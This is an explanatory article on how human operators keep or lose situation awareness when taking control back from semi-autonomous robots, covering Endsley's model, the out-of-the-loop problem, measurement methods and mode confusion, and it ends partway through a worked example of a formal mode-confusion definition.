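# Operator situation awareness when taking back control of a robot

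## What does an operator need to know to take over a robot?

Many robots and spacecraft work on their own for most of a task, and a human supervisor takes control when a fault occurs or a step exceeds what the machine can do. Situation awareness is the supervisor's grasp of what the robot is doing, what that means and what will happen next. Aviation researchers developed the idea for pilots. It matters in robotics because a supervisor who hasn't steered the robot for minutes or months may have very little situation awareness when taking over.

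Suppose an alarm alerts a remote operator that a robot arm has stopped halfway through changing a battery. In *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues (1999) gave this task to an arm that serviced a mock experiment bay, because similar work might be needed in space. Normally, the software finds the battery's handle with a camera, moves the arm above it, lowers the gripper and closes it until contact switches touch. It then compares the width of the closed gripper with that of the handle. If the widths match, the arm lifts the battery out and puts it down to one side. If not, the software reports an error and tries again.

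The operator did not see what led up to the stop, and the screen shows only an arm hanging motionless over an open bay. The operator cannot tell whether the gripper is holding the battery or missed it, how many attempts the arm has made, or whether the battery in view is the old one or its replacement. The arm may have stopped because of a fault, because the software is waiting for permission, or because a colleague on the last shift paused it. The picture may also be several seconds old. The operator does not know what the arm will do if they press the resume button, or whether the joystick will move it.

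### Three levels of awareness

The engineer Mica Endsley introduced the usual definition of situation awareness in 1988. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a 2000 talk on airliner cockpits, Endsley explained that awareness has three levels. Level 1 is perception of the relevant elements in the environment, within some volume of time and space. Level 2 is comprehension of what those elements mean. Level 3 is projection of their status into the near future.

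For the stopped arm, level 1 covers the gripper width, the joint angles, the error message and the camera view. Level 2 requires the operator to interpret this information using knowledge of the task. An operator who knows how thick the handle is can conclude from a gripper width of four millimetres that the gripper missed and that the battery is still in its socket. Level 3 is expecting that the software will try the grasp again, so that handing control back will send the arm down into the bay a second time. If a loose bolt is lying there, the operator needs to anticipate this movement to prevent damage.

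In Endsley's account, a person moves from one level to the next by using a mental model, which is the operator's own picture of how the system behaves. It guides which readings the operator attends to, what the operator takes them to mean, and what the operator expects to happen next. An operator who has never learned that the grasp routine repeats itself will not work it out by looking at the joint angles. Endsley also kept awareness separate from the decision and the action that follow it. An operator may understand the arm perfectly and still choose badly, or understand nothing and get lucky, which makes it hard to measure awareness by results.

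### What the person needs and what the robot needs

Endsley's list of things to be aware of includes altitude, fuel, icing and runway assignments, which suits a pilot, but robotics needed its own list. *Awareness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), by Jill Drury, Jean Scholtz and Holly Yanco, provided one. When one person works with one robot, the person needs to understand the robot's location, activities, status and surroundings, while the robot needs the commands that direct its work and the constraints under which it must carry them out.

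For an arm bolted to a bench, location means the position of each joint and the gripper. Activities are the steps the arm has finished and the step it was on. Status includes faults, power and who has control. Surroundings are the bay, the batteries and anything loose nearby.

The halves differ because the operator and the robot do different jobs. A motor can execute a velocity command correctly even if its software has no information about the person who sent it. The operator needs information about the arm to choose a sensible velocity, and a remote operator can get it only from the robot's own sensors. Constraints belong on the robot's side because the software may have to refuse or alter a command to respect some of them, such as the limit of a joint's travel.

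An operator seems to need to know more about the robot when control goes back and forth. While a person is steering, the software's stored picture of the world goes out of date. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues (1997), in *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, gave two examples: a person forgets to secure a fastener that the robot's next step depends on, or puts a tool down at a slightly different angle from the one the software expects. They thought the second was more common. An operator who takes over must therefore also leave the world in a condition from which the software can continue, and that requires some idea of what the software expects to find.

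### Which part of the robot is the operator taking over?

Robots of this kind usually have layered software: a fast reactive layer, a middle layer that sequences tasks, and a slower planning layer. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes how several groups arrived at this design independently around 1990. The reactive layer connects sensors to motors in tight feedback loops. On the battery-changing arm, this layer could run dozens of small programs, which the developers called skills, hundreds of times a second. The sequencing layer chooses which skill should be active and what to do if it fails. The planning layer's computations can take so long that the robot switches skills several times before a plan is ready.

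Gat explains the three layers of robot control software by what each one stores. The reactive layer keeps almost no memory, the sequencing layer holds memories of the past, and the planning layer holds predictions about the future. Joint readings don't show what an arm has already tried or what it was going to do later, so an operator taking over should check the sequencing layer for the first and the planning layer for the second.

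A person can issue commands at any of these layers. The table follows the scheme Kortenkamp and colleagues set out in 1997, with examples from the battery task.

| What the person commands | Where the command enters | Example | What still runs automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal | Planning layer | Finish the experiments in the bay | Sequencing and skills |
| A task step | Sequencing layer | Remove the battery | Skills |
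| A position or velocity | Reactive layer | Lower the gripper slowly | Safeguards and monitoring |
| A motor signal | The motors directly | Turn one joint | Nothing in the architecture |

Gat's three layers run as separate computational processes, so taking over one doesn't have to stop the others. On the battery-changing arm, the operator clicks a button marked "Level of Autonomy" and chooses "manual". The sequencer brings its current action to a safe stop and switches on the skills for remote control. The operator then drags an on-screen wireframe model of the arm to a new position and sends that position to the real arm. In Kortenkamp and colleagues' design, the software keeps blocking any movement past a joint's limit throughout. When the operator gives control back, the sequencer checks the state of the world before it resumes.

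The software can also keep monitoring while the operator has control. In the 1997 paper's worked example, set in a simulated space station, the operator decides to manually control one step of loading a light, and the software prompts the operator to grasp it with the left arm. The operator commands the right arm by mistake, and it closes on a fire extinguisher. The task does not advance, because the sequencer is still waiting for a left-arm grasp. The operator notices the mistake and grasps the light with the left arm, and the task continues. Meanwhile, the software has scanned the right arm and recorded that it is holding an extinguisher. The design is neat, but an operator who did not know what the sequencer was waiting for would just see a robot that had stopped responding. Both papers describe how the software should behave, but neither reports measurements of how well operators coped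 with it.

An operator can also take over only some of a robot's subsystems. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998) imagined an astronaut taking over a rover's camera while the rover kept driving its planned route. They also wanted the rover to override a driver who was about to tip it over or drain its batteries. Both features are sensible, but they add to what the operator has to know.

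"Manual" control keeps different safeguards on different systems. On the battery-changing arm it left joint protection switched on, whereas full teleoperation in the 1997 scheme bypassed the architecture and everything in it. An operator trained on the arm could therefore expect a safeguard that was absent in the 1997 scheme. This can lead to mode confusion, in which the operator expects the behaviour of one mode while the system is in another.

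### Ways of dividing control

Under supervisory control, a term from a 1967 article by William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, the person sets intermediate goals and the machine reaches some of them without help. Sheridan and William Verplank later distinguished two other arrangements: traded control, in which the human and machine take turns controlling the robot, and shared control, in which both act on it at the same time.

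*Shared and Traded Telerobotic Visual Control* illustrates the difference between shared and traded control with a camera on the end of a robot arm that has to follow a target. In shared mode, the operator's joystick commands some directions of motion while the tracking software commands the others. In traded mode, control can pass between the operator and the software. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) define shared control more narrowly in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*. They count control as shared only if person and robot interact continuously on a task that either could do alone in ideal conditions. A warning light therefore does not qualify, because it helps the human perceive but leaves all the action to them.

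In traded control, a takeover is the moment when the operator assumes control from the autonomous system. Handover is the broader term for the whole procedure of passing control from one controller to another, in either direction. Abbink and colleagues preferred traded control when the operator has enough time to get back into the loop, because the operator can then safely attend to something else. But they noted that a robot's competence changes with its circumstances, so nobody can reliably predict when control will have to be traded. Traded control also exposes the operator to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been monitoring automation are less able to detect a failure and take over.

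### Five stages of a takeover

A takeover has five stages, though in practice they overlap and people go back and repeat them.

1. **Noticing.** The operator registers that the arm needs attention, either from a takeover request (a signal from the system asking for control) or by spotting something odd.
2. **Orienting.** The operator builds up the three levels of awareness. For this stage Dorais and colleagues asked for easy access to current states, recent activities and configuration changes.
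3. **Deciding.** The operator chooses what to do and at which layer. A single corrected task step may be enough, and sometimes the right choice is to leave the arm alone until an engineer has looked at it.
4. **Acting.** The operator selects the mode and sends the command.
5. **Stabilising.** The operator checks that the arm responded as intended and corrects it until its behaviour is steady and predictable.

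The time budget is the time between the first signal and the moment when control must be effective. It depends on whether the robot has a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without harm. A robot arm with its brakes on can usually wait for hours, so its operator has more time than the operator of a spacecraft that is losing power and cannot wait safely.

An operator can orient to one part of a situation and act on it before noticing another, as happened in a well-documented aviation accident. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali in Colombia entered the letter R into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. By Endsley's account the crew took more than a minute to notice and then spent several minutes working out what had happened. They turned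 back towards their course, but they had been descending the whole time, and nothing indicates that they realised how close the ground was. The aircraft hit a mountain. The crew had worked out their horizontal position but not their height above the terrain. An operator who has discovered why a gripper missed may likewise be unaware of where the arm's elbow is.

### How researchers measure awareness

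Situation awareness is a mental state, so every method measures it indirectly. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews covering more than 477 studies, counted 38 measurement tools and found limited evidence of validity for most. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) was the best supported.

In SAGAT, the experimenter pauses a simulated task at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions with known answers, such as whether the gripper is holding anything or which step comes next. Separate questions can test each of Endsley's levels. The method needs a simulator because a real rover on a slope cannot be frozen. It also depends on memory, so an operator who doesn't remember a joint angle gets no credit for being able to find it at a glance on the right display.

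Asking questions during the task avoids the freeze. The screens stay on, and the experimenter records the speed and accuracy of each answer. But the questions also give hints. An operator who is asked "what is the gripper width?" will look at the gripper width, and may discover the fault only because of the question. Answering also takes attention away from the takeover when the operator has least to spare.

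When operators think aloud as they work, their spoken reports can reveal a wrong mental model that no prepared question would have revealed. But the reports leave out whatever operators do without putting it into words, and operators tend to fall silent when they are busiest.

Self-rating is cheap and works outside the laboratory. The best-known scale, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), combines ratings of understanding (U), demands on attention (D) and supply of attention (S) into one score:

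SA = U − (D − S)

Operators rating their own awareness cannot account for things they don't know they missed. The SART formula makes this problem worse in a quiet control room, because low demand raises the score, and an operator who has overlooked a fault may well find the task undemanding. In *Situation awareness measurement*, Salmon and colleagues reviewed SAGAT, SART and other measures for use in military command systems and concluded that a valid and reliable technique for that setting did not yet exist. Researchers who apply a cockpit measure to robots will probably have to validate it again.

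Diagnosis tasks come closest to what a takeover demands. The experimenter plants a fault, hands over the robot and records whether the operator identifies the cause, and how quickly. An operator may still reach the right diagnosis by a lucky guess or by habitually blaming the same part, such as the gripper. If the diagnosis is wrong, the experimenter cannot tell from it whether the operator overlooked a reading, misunderstood it or lacked the technical knowledge to use it, and each of these problems needs a different solution.

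## Why does that knowledge fade while the robot works alone?

An operator who starts the battery-changing arm in the morning knows which battery is the old one, what the arm will do first and where the loose tools are. If the arm stops two hours later, part of that knowledge is out of date because the arm has been moving things. Even an operator who watches the arm may miss some of these changes, because people tend to take in less when they watch automation than when they do the work themselves. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris proposed that automation lowers awareness because people monitor it poorly, process information passively and get different feedback from the system. Operators may also lose manual skill, which can spoil a takeover even when they know what the robot is doing.

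Most of the evidence comes from pilots, air traffic controllers and students doing simulated tasks, so applying it to robots is partly inference.

### Poor monitoring

Vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention to something that rarely changes, can decline after as little as 30 minutes, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015). Someone who watches a quiet robot for an eight-hour shift would spend most of it past that point.

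The US Aviation Safety Reporting System defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state (quoted in Gawron, 2019, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*). A complacent operator doesn't check the gripper width because the last two hundred grasps worked. In one experiment that Gawron describes, a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

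Operators who fail to monitor a robot may be distracted rather than lazy. Debra Jones and Endsley sorted the awareness errors in 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992, and failure to monitor was the largest group. The most frequent reason for it was that another task had distracted the pilots. Gawron gives the example of the Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in 1972. Its crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was descending. An operator who looks after several robots faces a similar distraction whenever one of them needs help.

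Some people may be more prone to complacency than others, though the evidence is ambiguous. Gawron reports a test in which 40 students monitored an automated system for failures while they managed fuel and tracked a target by hand. Those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at the monitoring, but also at the tracking, which was not automated. Complacency scores correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses of attention, so the complacency questionnaire may have identified people whose minds wander.

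### Watching without working it out

Moving the arm by hand demands more thought than watching it, even watching it closely. The operator has to decide where the gripper should go, predict how the arm will move and compare that prediction with what happens, so each command tests the operator's mental model. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) contrasts this with the work of a passive information processor, who scans the displays and accepts or rejects what another controller does. A passive operator can read every number correctly without working out what the numbers mean together.

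Several older experiments fit this account. In 1982, Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens found that people detected a change in a system's dynamics more slowly when they monitored an automatic controller than when they controlled the system themselves. Marquez and Ramirez (2014) recount this finding in *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*. But a person who holds the stick also feels the system respond, so faster detection may come partly from this extra feedback.

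Air traffic controllers direct aircraft without steering them by hand. *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002) describes a simulation in which 16 controllers took turns at two positions. The radar controller directed the aircraft, and the data controller assisted and planned ahead. Controllers had better awareness of the traffic when they directed it. Differences in ability cannot explain this because the same people worked both positions, but the positions also had different duties and gave people reasons to look at different displays.

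### Changed feedback

Automation can also remove the signs that something is going wrong. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that was gradually losing power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would probably have felt the growing pull to one side.

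A robot arm could hide a fault in the same way. If a joint begins to stick, the controller can keep the arm on course by increasing the motor current. An operator who sees only the joint angles would think the arm was healthy until the motor reached its limit. Watching more closely would not help, because the screen does not show the motor current. The aviation-safety researcher Barshi makes the same point with a phrase from Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who described some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong". Barshi argues that designers cannot rule out that a machine will be wrong, but can at least stop it from being silent.

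### The 1995 experiment

Endsley and Kiris wanted to know which of these mechanisms did the damage. Their participants made decisions in a car navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that draws on stored knowledge to recommend a choice. The experiment compared five levels of operator control:

1. **Manual.** The person decided without help.
2. **Decision support.** The system made recommendations and the person decided.
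3. **Consensual.** The system decided, but needed the person's consent to act.
4. **Monitored.** The system decided and acted unless the person vetoed the decision.
5. **Full automation.** The system decided and acted, and the person could not intervene.

The expert system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Endsley and Kiris timed those decisions and asked questions to measure the participants' awareness at each of Endsley's three levels.

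People with lower awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and the delay was greatest after full automation. According to Willems and Heiney's summary of the result, participants who had stayed involved in the decisions kept more awareness and were better able to do the task manually when they had to.

Participants who had worked with automation did about as well as the manual group on awareness questions about basic facts (level 1, perception), but worse on questions about what those facts meant for the task (level 2, comprehension). If they had stopped watching, or if the displays had left out information, they should have done worse on level 1 too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing.

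This is a good argument, but it relies on ruling out other explanations and applies to only one task. Complacency has much less time to develop in a laboratory session than over months beside a reliable robot, and this expert system's failure was not hidden the way a sticking joint might be. A NASA lecture on the out-of-the-loop problem distinguishes between failing to notice that something is wrong and noticing it but failing to understand it. Decision time after a failure mainly reflects how well people understand the problem, so poor vigilance, complacency and missing feedback could still be the main reasons people fail to notice one.

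The finding means that an arm operator who has watched the numbers all morning without having to use them may need time to work out that the gripper has missed, even with the gripper width and the error message in clear view.

### Losing the skill as well

Kaber and Endsley list the decay of manual skill separately from failing vigilance, complacency and loss of awareness. An operator who takes over the stopped arm may know from the log that the battery is still in its socket, but knock the gripper against the bay because they have not used the joystick for a year. More practice would help this operator, but not one who practised on a simulator yesterday and moves the arm well while wrongly assuming that the empty gripper is holding a battery.

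Loss of skill is unlikely to explain Endsley and Kiris's result, because choosing a route takes no dexterity and participants hardly had time to forget how to do it.

The loss of manual skill and the loss of awareness are still connected. In Kessel and Wickens's experiment, people who had first controlled the system by hand were better at detecting changes when they later monitored it, presumably because they had learned how it should respond. An operator who goes a year without driving the arm may lose both the feel of the joystick and the sense of how the arm normally behaves, and then monitor it less well.

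### Ten pilots landing on the Moon

Marquez and Ramirez found no sign of the problem in an experiment closer to robotics and spaceflight. Ten pilots each completed 32 test trials of the last part of a lunar landing in a moving simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. An autopilot flew the descent in half of the trials, and the pilot controlled pitch, roll and rate of descent in the other half.

In some trials, one of two failures occurred. Either a thruster got stuck on, jolting the cab and tilting the lander, or the radar malfunctioned, making the altitude and speed readings jitter. The pilot had to report the failure and identify which one it was. Marquez and Ramirez randomly assigned five pilots to a group with failures in 25% of trials and five to a group with failures in 75%. The table gives the average rates. A failure counted as diagnosed only if the pilot named the right cause, and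 a false alarm was a report when nothing had failed.

| Trials with a failure | Who flew | Failures diagnosed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Autopilot | 83% | 12% |
| 25% | Pilot | 78% | 26% |
| 75% | Autopilot | 93% | 13% |
| 75% | Pilot | 92% | 15% |

(The paper's text gives 87.5% as the overall diagnosis rate for the 25% group, which does not fit the separate figures of 83% and 78%.)

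Neither rate means much alone, because a pilot who reported a failure on every trial would never miss one. Marquez and Ramirez therefore combined them into a measure of sensitivity, d′:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A pilot who diagnosed 93% of failures and raised false alarms in 13% of normal trials would score about 2.6, and one with rates of 78% and 26% would score about 1.4. A higher score means the pilot was better at telling a failure from ordinary variation.

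Pilots' sensitivity to failures did not differ significantly between automatic and manual flight (p = 0.237). They did slightly better when the autopilot flew, and one pilot remarked that failures were easier to detect that way. Pilots who saw frequent failures had higher sensitivity than those who saw fewer, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much evidence they seemed to need before reporting a failure.

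With five pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of automation. The effect of frequency could also be due to practice, since pilots in the 75% group met 24 failures during the test and those in the 25% group met eight.

A more basic doubt is whether these pilots were ever out of the loop. They knew their job was to look for failures, and half of their training trials contained one. An automatic trial lasted 80 seconds, and any failure came 45 to 60 seconds after the start, so vigilance had no time to fade. In both kinds of flight the pilots called out altitude, fuel and landmarks as they descended, which made them keep processing the information. The failures were in the spacecraft, never in the autopilot, and a pilot who diagnosed one during an automatic landing did not have to take over and fly.

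The result is therefore weak evidence against the out-of-the-loop problem, and better evidence that people can monitor a machine well for a minute when they expect trouble. Marquez and Ramirez describe an earlier study in which the automation did fail. Bernd Lorenz and colleagues had 24 people manage faults in a simulated spacecraft, and performance under high automation dropped noticeably after the failure. Yet the way participants sampled information suggested that automation had freed them to monitor the whole system. High automation can apparently give people time to monitor the system and still make its own failure hard to handle.

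The frequency result, if it holds up, matters more for robots, because even the "low" group saw a failure in every fourth trial, while the supervisor of a dependable robot may see one a month.

### Is "loss of situation awareness" an explanation?

All of this assumes that low awareness causes poor takeovers. Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, has long objected to the way investigators use that idea. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that terms such as complacency and situation awareness often replace one label with another. For example, an investigator might say that a crew missed a problem because they had lost situation awareness, when the only evidence of that loss is that they missed the problem.

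Endsley's 2000 talk on cockpits classifies the Cali crew's delay in working out what their automation was doing as a loss of level 2 awareness, which only restates the delay in other words. Endsley also cited a review in which poor awareness was a major causal factor in 88% of airline accidents associated with human error. Such a high figure is unsurprising, because an investigator who already knows that an aircraft hit a mountain can nearly always find something the crew did not know.

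The label can also imply that the operator is at fault. In 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Massachusetts after its satellite receiver lost its signal and the autopilot kept steering by estimated positions. Official investigators faulted the watch officers for what they failed to do "despite repeated indications". In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) argue that this behaviour is predictable from research showing that people monitor automation poorly, trust systems that have been reliable and rely on warnings instead of manual checks.

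In *Situation Awareness: Operationally Necessary and Scientifically Grounded* (2015), Endsley replied to Dekker that awareness research studies how displays, workload and automation lead capable people to miss things, so a finding of low awareness should start the inquiry into causes. Researchers can also measure awareness independently of the error it is supposed to explain. For example, the SAGAT method freezes the task to question the operator, so the answers are recorded before anyone knows how the takeover will go.

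In *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, a dissertation from Texas Tech University, 72 people looked for impending collisions with the help of automation. For some participants the automation only gathered information, while for others it analysed the information, chose an action or carried one out. When the automation became unreliable, people with more extensive automation took longer to spot a collision. Their poorer awareness of the aircraft's altitudes and destinations statistically accounted for the delay. The experimenter did not vary awareness independently, so some third factor could have both reduced awareness and slowed detection, but the result is what Endsley's account predicts.

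The second result doesn't fit that account well. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people recovered from failures better when they had kept some part in carrying out the task, yet their awareness was higher at some of the more automated levels. This mismatch helps Endsley answer the charge of circularity, because measured awareness and recovery could not have differed in this way if poor awareness were just another name for the error. It also means that a takeover requires more than awareness.

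So Dekker's criticism is stronger against accident reports than against experiments. The conclusion that "the operator lost situation awareness" would explain very little in a report on the stopped arm. An engineer could act on a finding that the operator thought the battery was out because the screen never showed the failed grasp.

### Does the problem persist?

The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning warned against relying too heavily on constrained laboratory tasks. They agreed with Kaber that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators of real, complex systems behave. Supervising delivery robots in 2026 is quite different from choosing routes, as students did in the 1995 study.

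Researchers have recently begun to study what such supervisors look at. In *Attune* (2026), Zhou, Hong and Porfirio tracked people's eyes as they watched video of two robots, each shown from three cameras, and then asked them why their gaze had moved. Some patterns were shared and others varied between participants. Earlier work they draw on suggests that people look at a view more if it is conspicuous, if they expect something to happen there, if the event would matter and if looking takes little effort. If so, operators will look less often at a reliable robot because they expect nothing to happen. But the participants did not have to take over a failed robot, so the study cannot show whether they would have been slow to do so.

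The out-of-the-loop problem probably persists among remote robot supervisors, because its proposed causes lie in human attention and in how much information the machine gives. Its size in that job is unknown, and the relative importance of its causes may also have changed. Zhou and colleagues note that some operators watch camera feeds continuously, while others respond only when an alert calls them to a particular robot. Operators who watch continuously can be affected by every mechanism that Endsley and Kiris described. Those who respond to alerts have often not been watching at all, so they have to work out the robot's situation from scratch when an alert sounds.

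## How do operators lose track of what is controlling the robot?

An operator who answers an alert has to find out where the robot is, what it has done, and what is controlling it. On the stopped battery-changing arm, the sequencer may still be running, a safeguard may be blocking the joystick, or a colleague may have left the arm in manual control. Each of these is a mode, a condition that determines how the system will respond to the next command or event. An operator who assumes the wrong mode can fail to predict what the arm will do when they touch the joystick, even if they read every joint angle correctly.

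Such mode confusion can lead to a mode error, an action that would have been right in a different mode. It can also lead to an automation surprise, in which the system does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something they expected.

### From word processors to airliners

Psychologists first studied mode errors on simple devices. *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) gives two everyday examples. If someone hits the Insert key without noticing, they type over text they meant to keep. Lifting a ringing cordless phone from its cradle answers the call, so pressing the talk button afterward cuts the caller off.

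Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, drew on the psychologist Donald Norman's recipe for producing mode errors, which is to have people do something one way in one mode and another way in another. A mode error therefore needs both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine in which the same action has different effects in different modes. A designer can prevent the error by changing the machine, even if people lose track of the mode just as often.

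Early airliner autopilots had few modes and showed the active one in a fixed place. Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that later systems spread their modes over several displays and could run for a long time before a wrong setting had any visible effect, whereas a mode mistake in a word processor usually shows within a few words. These systems could also change mode without a pilot's command, for example on reaching a target altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. A pilot could therefore cause trouble by failing to intervene, unlike the user of a word processor, which changes mode only when somebody presses a key.

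A change of this kind is an indirect mode transition. Sarter and Woods explained it with a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft pitches down to hold its speed, ignoring any altitude limits the crew has programmed. A pilot can select it by choosing a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. But once the aircraft comes within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, it automatically enters another mode, in which choosing a lower altitude is enough to start an open descent. The effect of choosing a lower altitude therefore depends on a threshold the aircraft may have just crossed. One crew entered OPEN DESCENT this way and didn't realize it until ten seconds before the aircraft hit the ground.

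### What pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods then had 20 airline pilots fly a mission in a simulator. They wrote the scenario so that certain events would reveal whether a pilot knew what the automation was doing.

In one event, an aborted takeoff, the pilot needed full manual control of the throttles to stop the aircraft, which meant disconnecting the automatic throttle first. Of the 20 pilots, 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust, so they left it on. Some could describe the active modes correctly when questioned afterwards, but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Only four pilots managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them followed the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

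In another event, air traffic control told the pilots to leave the automatic approach mode immediately to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of several ways to do this, and 14 believed in at least one inappropriate method. Only five knew when to expect the indication that the mode for abandoning a landing had become available. Several pilots entered a new target for the flight path without activating a mode that would fly to it, and were surprised when the aircraft carried on as before. Sarter and Woods suggested that these pilots were treating the automation like a human colleague, who would have understood that they wanted the new target followed.

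The scenario was meant to expose gaps in knowledge, so its failure rates are poor evidence of how often pilots get into trouble on ordinary flights. But the pilots were in the middle of flying, so a long spell of passive monitoring cannot explain their errors. Much of the trouble was that they had never fully learned how the modes worked or interacted. An operator can have the same gaps on the first day with a robot, before awareness has had time to fade.

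Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an instruction just beforehand, the user's mental model has gaps, and the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They also found that crews seldom discovered their mistake from the displays and usually noticed it when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend. By then, there might be little time to recover.

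Drivers seem to find out in the same way. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a road study in which people drove a Tesla Model S with partial automation. Several believed that the car was steering itself when it was not. They often found out from the researchers in the car or from the car's unexpected behaviour, rather than from the dashboard. One man realised only when he noticed that he was having to steer.

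### Why layered robots invite the problem

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) lists three things that can trigger a change of mode: a user's command, a predefined condition, and a stimulus from the environment. The paper is about automation in general, but a robot with layered software can have all three at once. The operator selects manual control. Without any action from the operator, the sequencer switches to a different skill when a step succeeds or fails, and the reactive layer responds to its sensors many times a second.

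The reactive layer causes the most trouble during a takeover because it sits between the operator's hand and the motors. If the operator of the battery-changing arm pushes the joystick and the elbow does not move, the joint protection may have blocked the command, a motor may have failed, the radio link may have dropped, or the sequencer may never have released the arm. These causes all look the same on a screen that shows only the arm. An operator who assumes the wrong cause may push harder, restart the software or report a broken motor.

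Most operators would want the safeguard anyway, and it probably couldn't wait for their consent. A rover that waited before braking at the edge of a slope would brake too late. But the designer can make sure the operator is notified when the safeguard acts. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes the requirement that a robot notify its operator of mode changes in safety-critical operations.

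The layers can also be in different modes at the same time. "Manual" on the arm's screen indicates where movement commands come from, but not whether joint protection is on or what the sequencer is waiting for. Several people may also have changed these settings. Sarter and Woods noted that a system is harder to track when more than one person can operate it, because its response to the next input may depend on earlier inputs that the current user never saw. This problem applies to every operator who takes over from a colleague or from the software.

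### A definition that a computer can check

By the early 2000s there was a large literature on mode confusion but no exact definition of it. Jan Bredereke and Axel Lankenau of the University of Bremen proposed one, which they developed most fully in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (2004). They started from the rule that a machine must not surprise its user. It can break this rule by doing something the user thought impossible, or by not doing something the user thought certain. After dialling a number, for example, a caller expects either a ringing tone or an engaged tone, and would be surprised by silence or by their own phone ringing.

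Bredereke and Lankenau treated the user's mental model as a specification and asked whether the machine, as the user perceives it, correctly implements that specification. If it does, computer scientists say that the perceived machine *refines* the mental model. The user then perceives only what the mental model allows, and everything the mental model guarantees does happen.

To state this formally, they used a mathematical language for describing processes called CSP. A *trace* is a sequence of events that a process can go through. A *failure* is a pair (s, X), which means that after the trace s the process may refuse every event in the set X. Let P be the machine's behaviour as the user perceives it, and M the behaviour that the user's mental model leads them to expect. Then P refines M, written M ⊑ P, if and only if

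traces(P) ⊆ traces(M) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(M)

The first condition rules out events the user thought impossible. The second rules out a refusal when the user was counting on a response. An automation surprise occurs if P does not refine M.

P differs from what the machine actually does because the user's senses may miss events or register them late. M also includes the user's beliefs about their own senses. For example, someone who knows they can't see behind them allows for events there that they won't perceive.

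Many surprises are harmless, so the last step is to reduce both descriptions to what matters for safety. If P_safe and M_safe are the reduced versions, there is a mode confusion if and only if P_safe does not refine M_safe. Mode confusion is therefore an automation surprise that matters for safety. A mode here is a set of possible future behaviours that differs from other such sets in a way that matters for safety. In Bredereke and Lankenau's example, a wheelchair is about to turn its wheels to 30 or 35 degrees. These are different states, but they belong to the same mode if the difference does not affect whether the chair avoids an obstacle.

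The definition covers every possible sequence of events, so an engineer can check a design for mode confusion before anyone has experienced it.

Most earlier researchers wanted the operator's mental model to match the machine exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau argued that this is stricter than necessary, because people can safely be unsure of something if they know that they are unsure. For example, an operator who expects a robot arm to grasp again some time in the next minute will not be surprised when it does. They conceded that a mental model with too many open possibilities is hard to keep in mind, which may cause mistakes.

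Their definition oddly implies that an operator who has just answered an alert and has no idea what the arm will do can't be confused about its mode, only ignorant of it, because they have no expectations to contradict. That operator will probably look for information before touching anything, while one who is sure that the arm is in manual control has less reason to look.

### Why the surprise comes late

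Bredereke and Lankenau illustrated mode confusion with a small machine that has two inputs, a and b, and three outputs, x, y and z. The machine has four modes, but the user knows of only three. If the user always enters a, the machine cycles through x, y and z in that order, as the user expects.

Now suppose the user enters b at the second step. This puts the machine into the fourth mode, but the user believes that b has the same effect as a at that step.

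| Input | Machine's output | Output the user expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a | x | x |
| 2: b | y | y |
| 3: a | z | z |
| 4: a | z | x |

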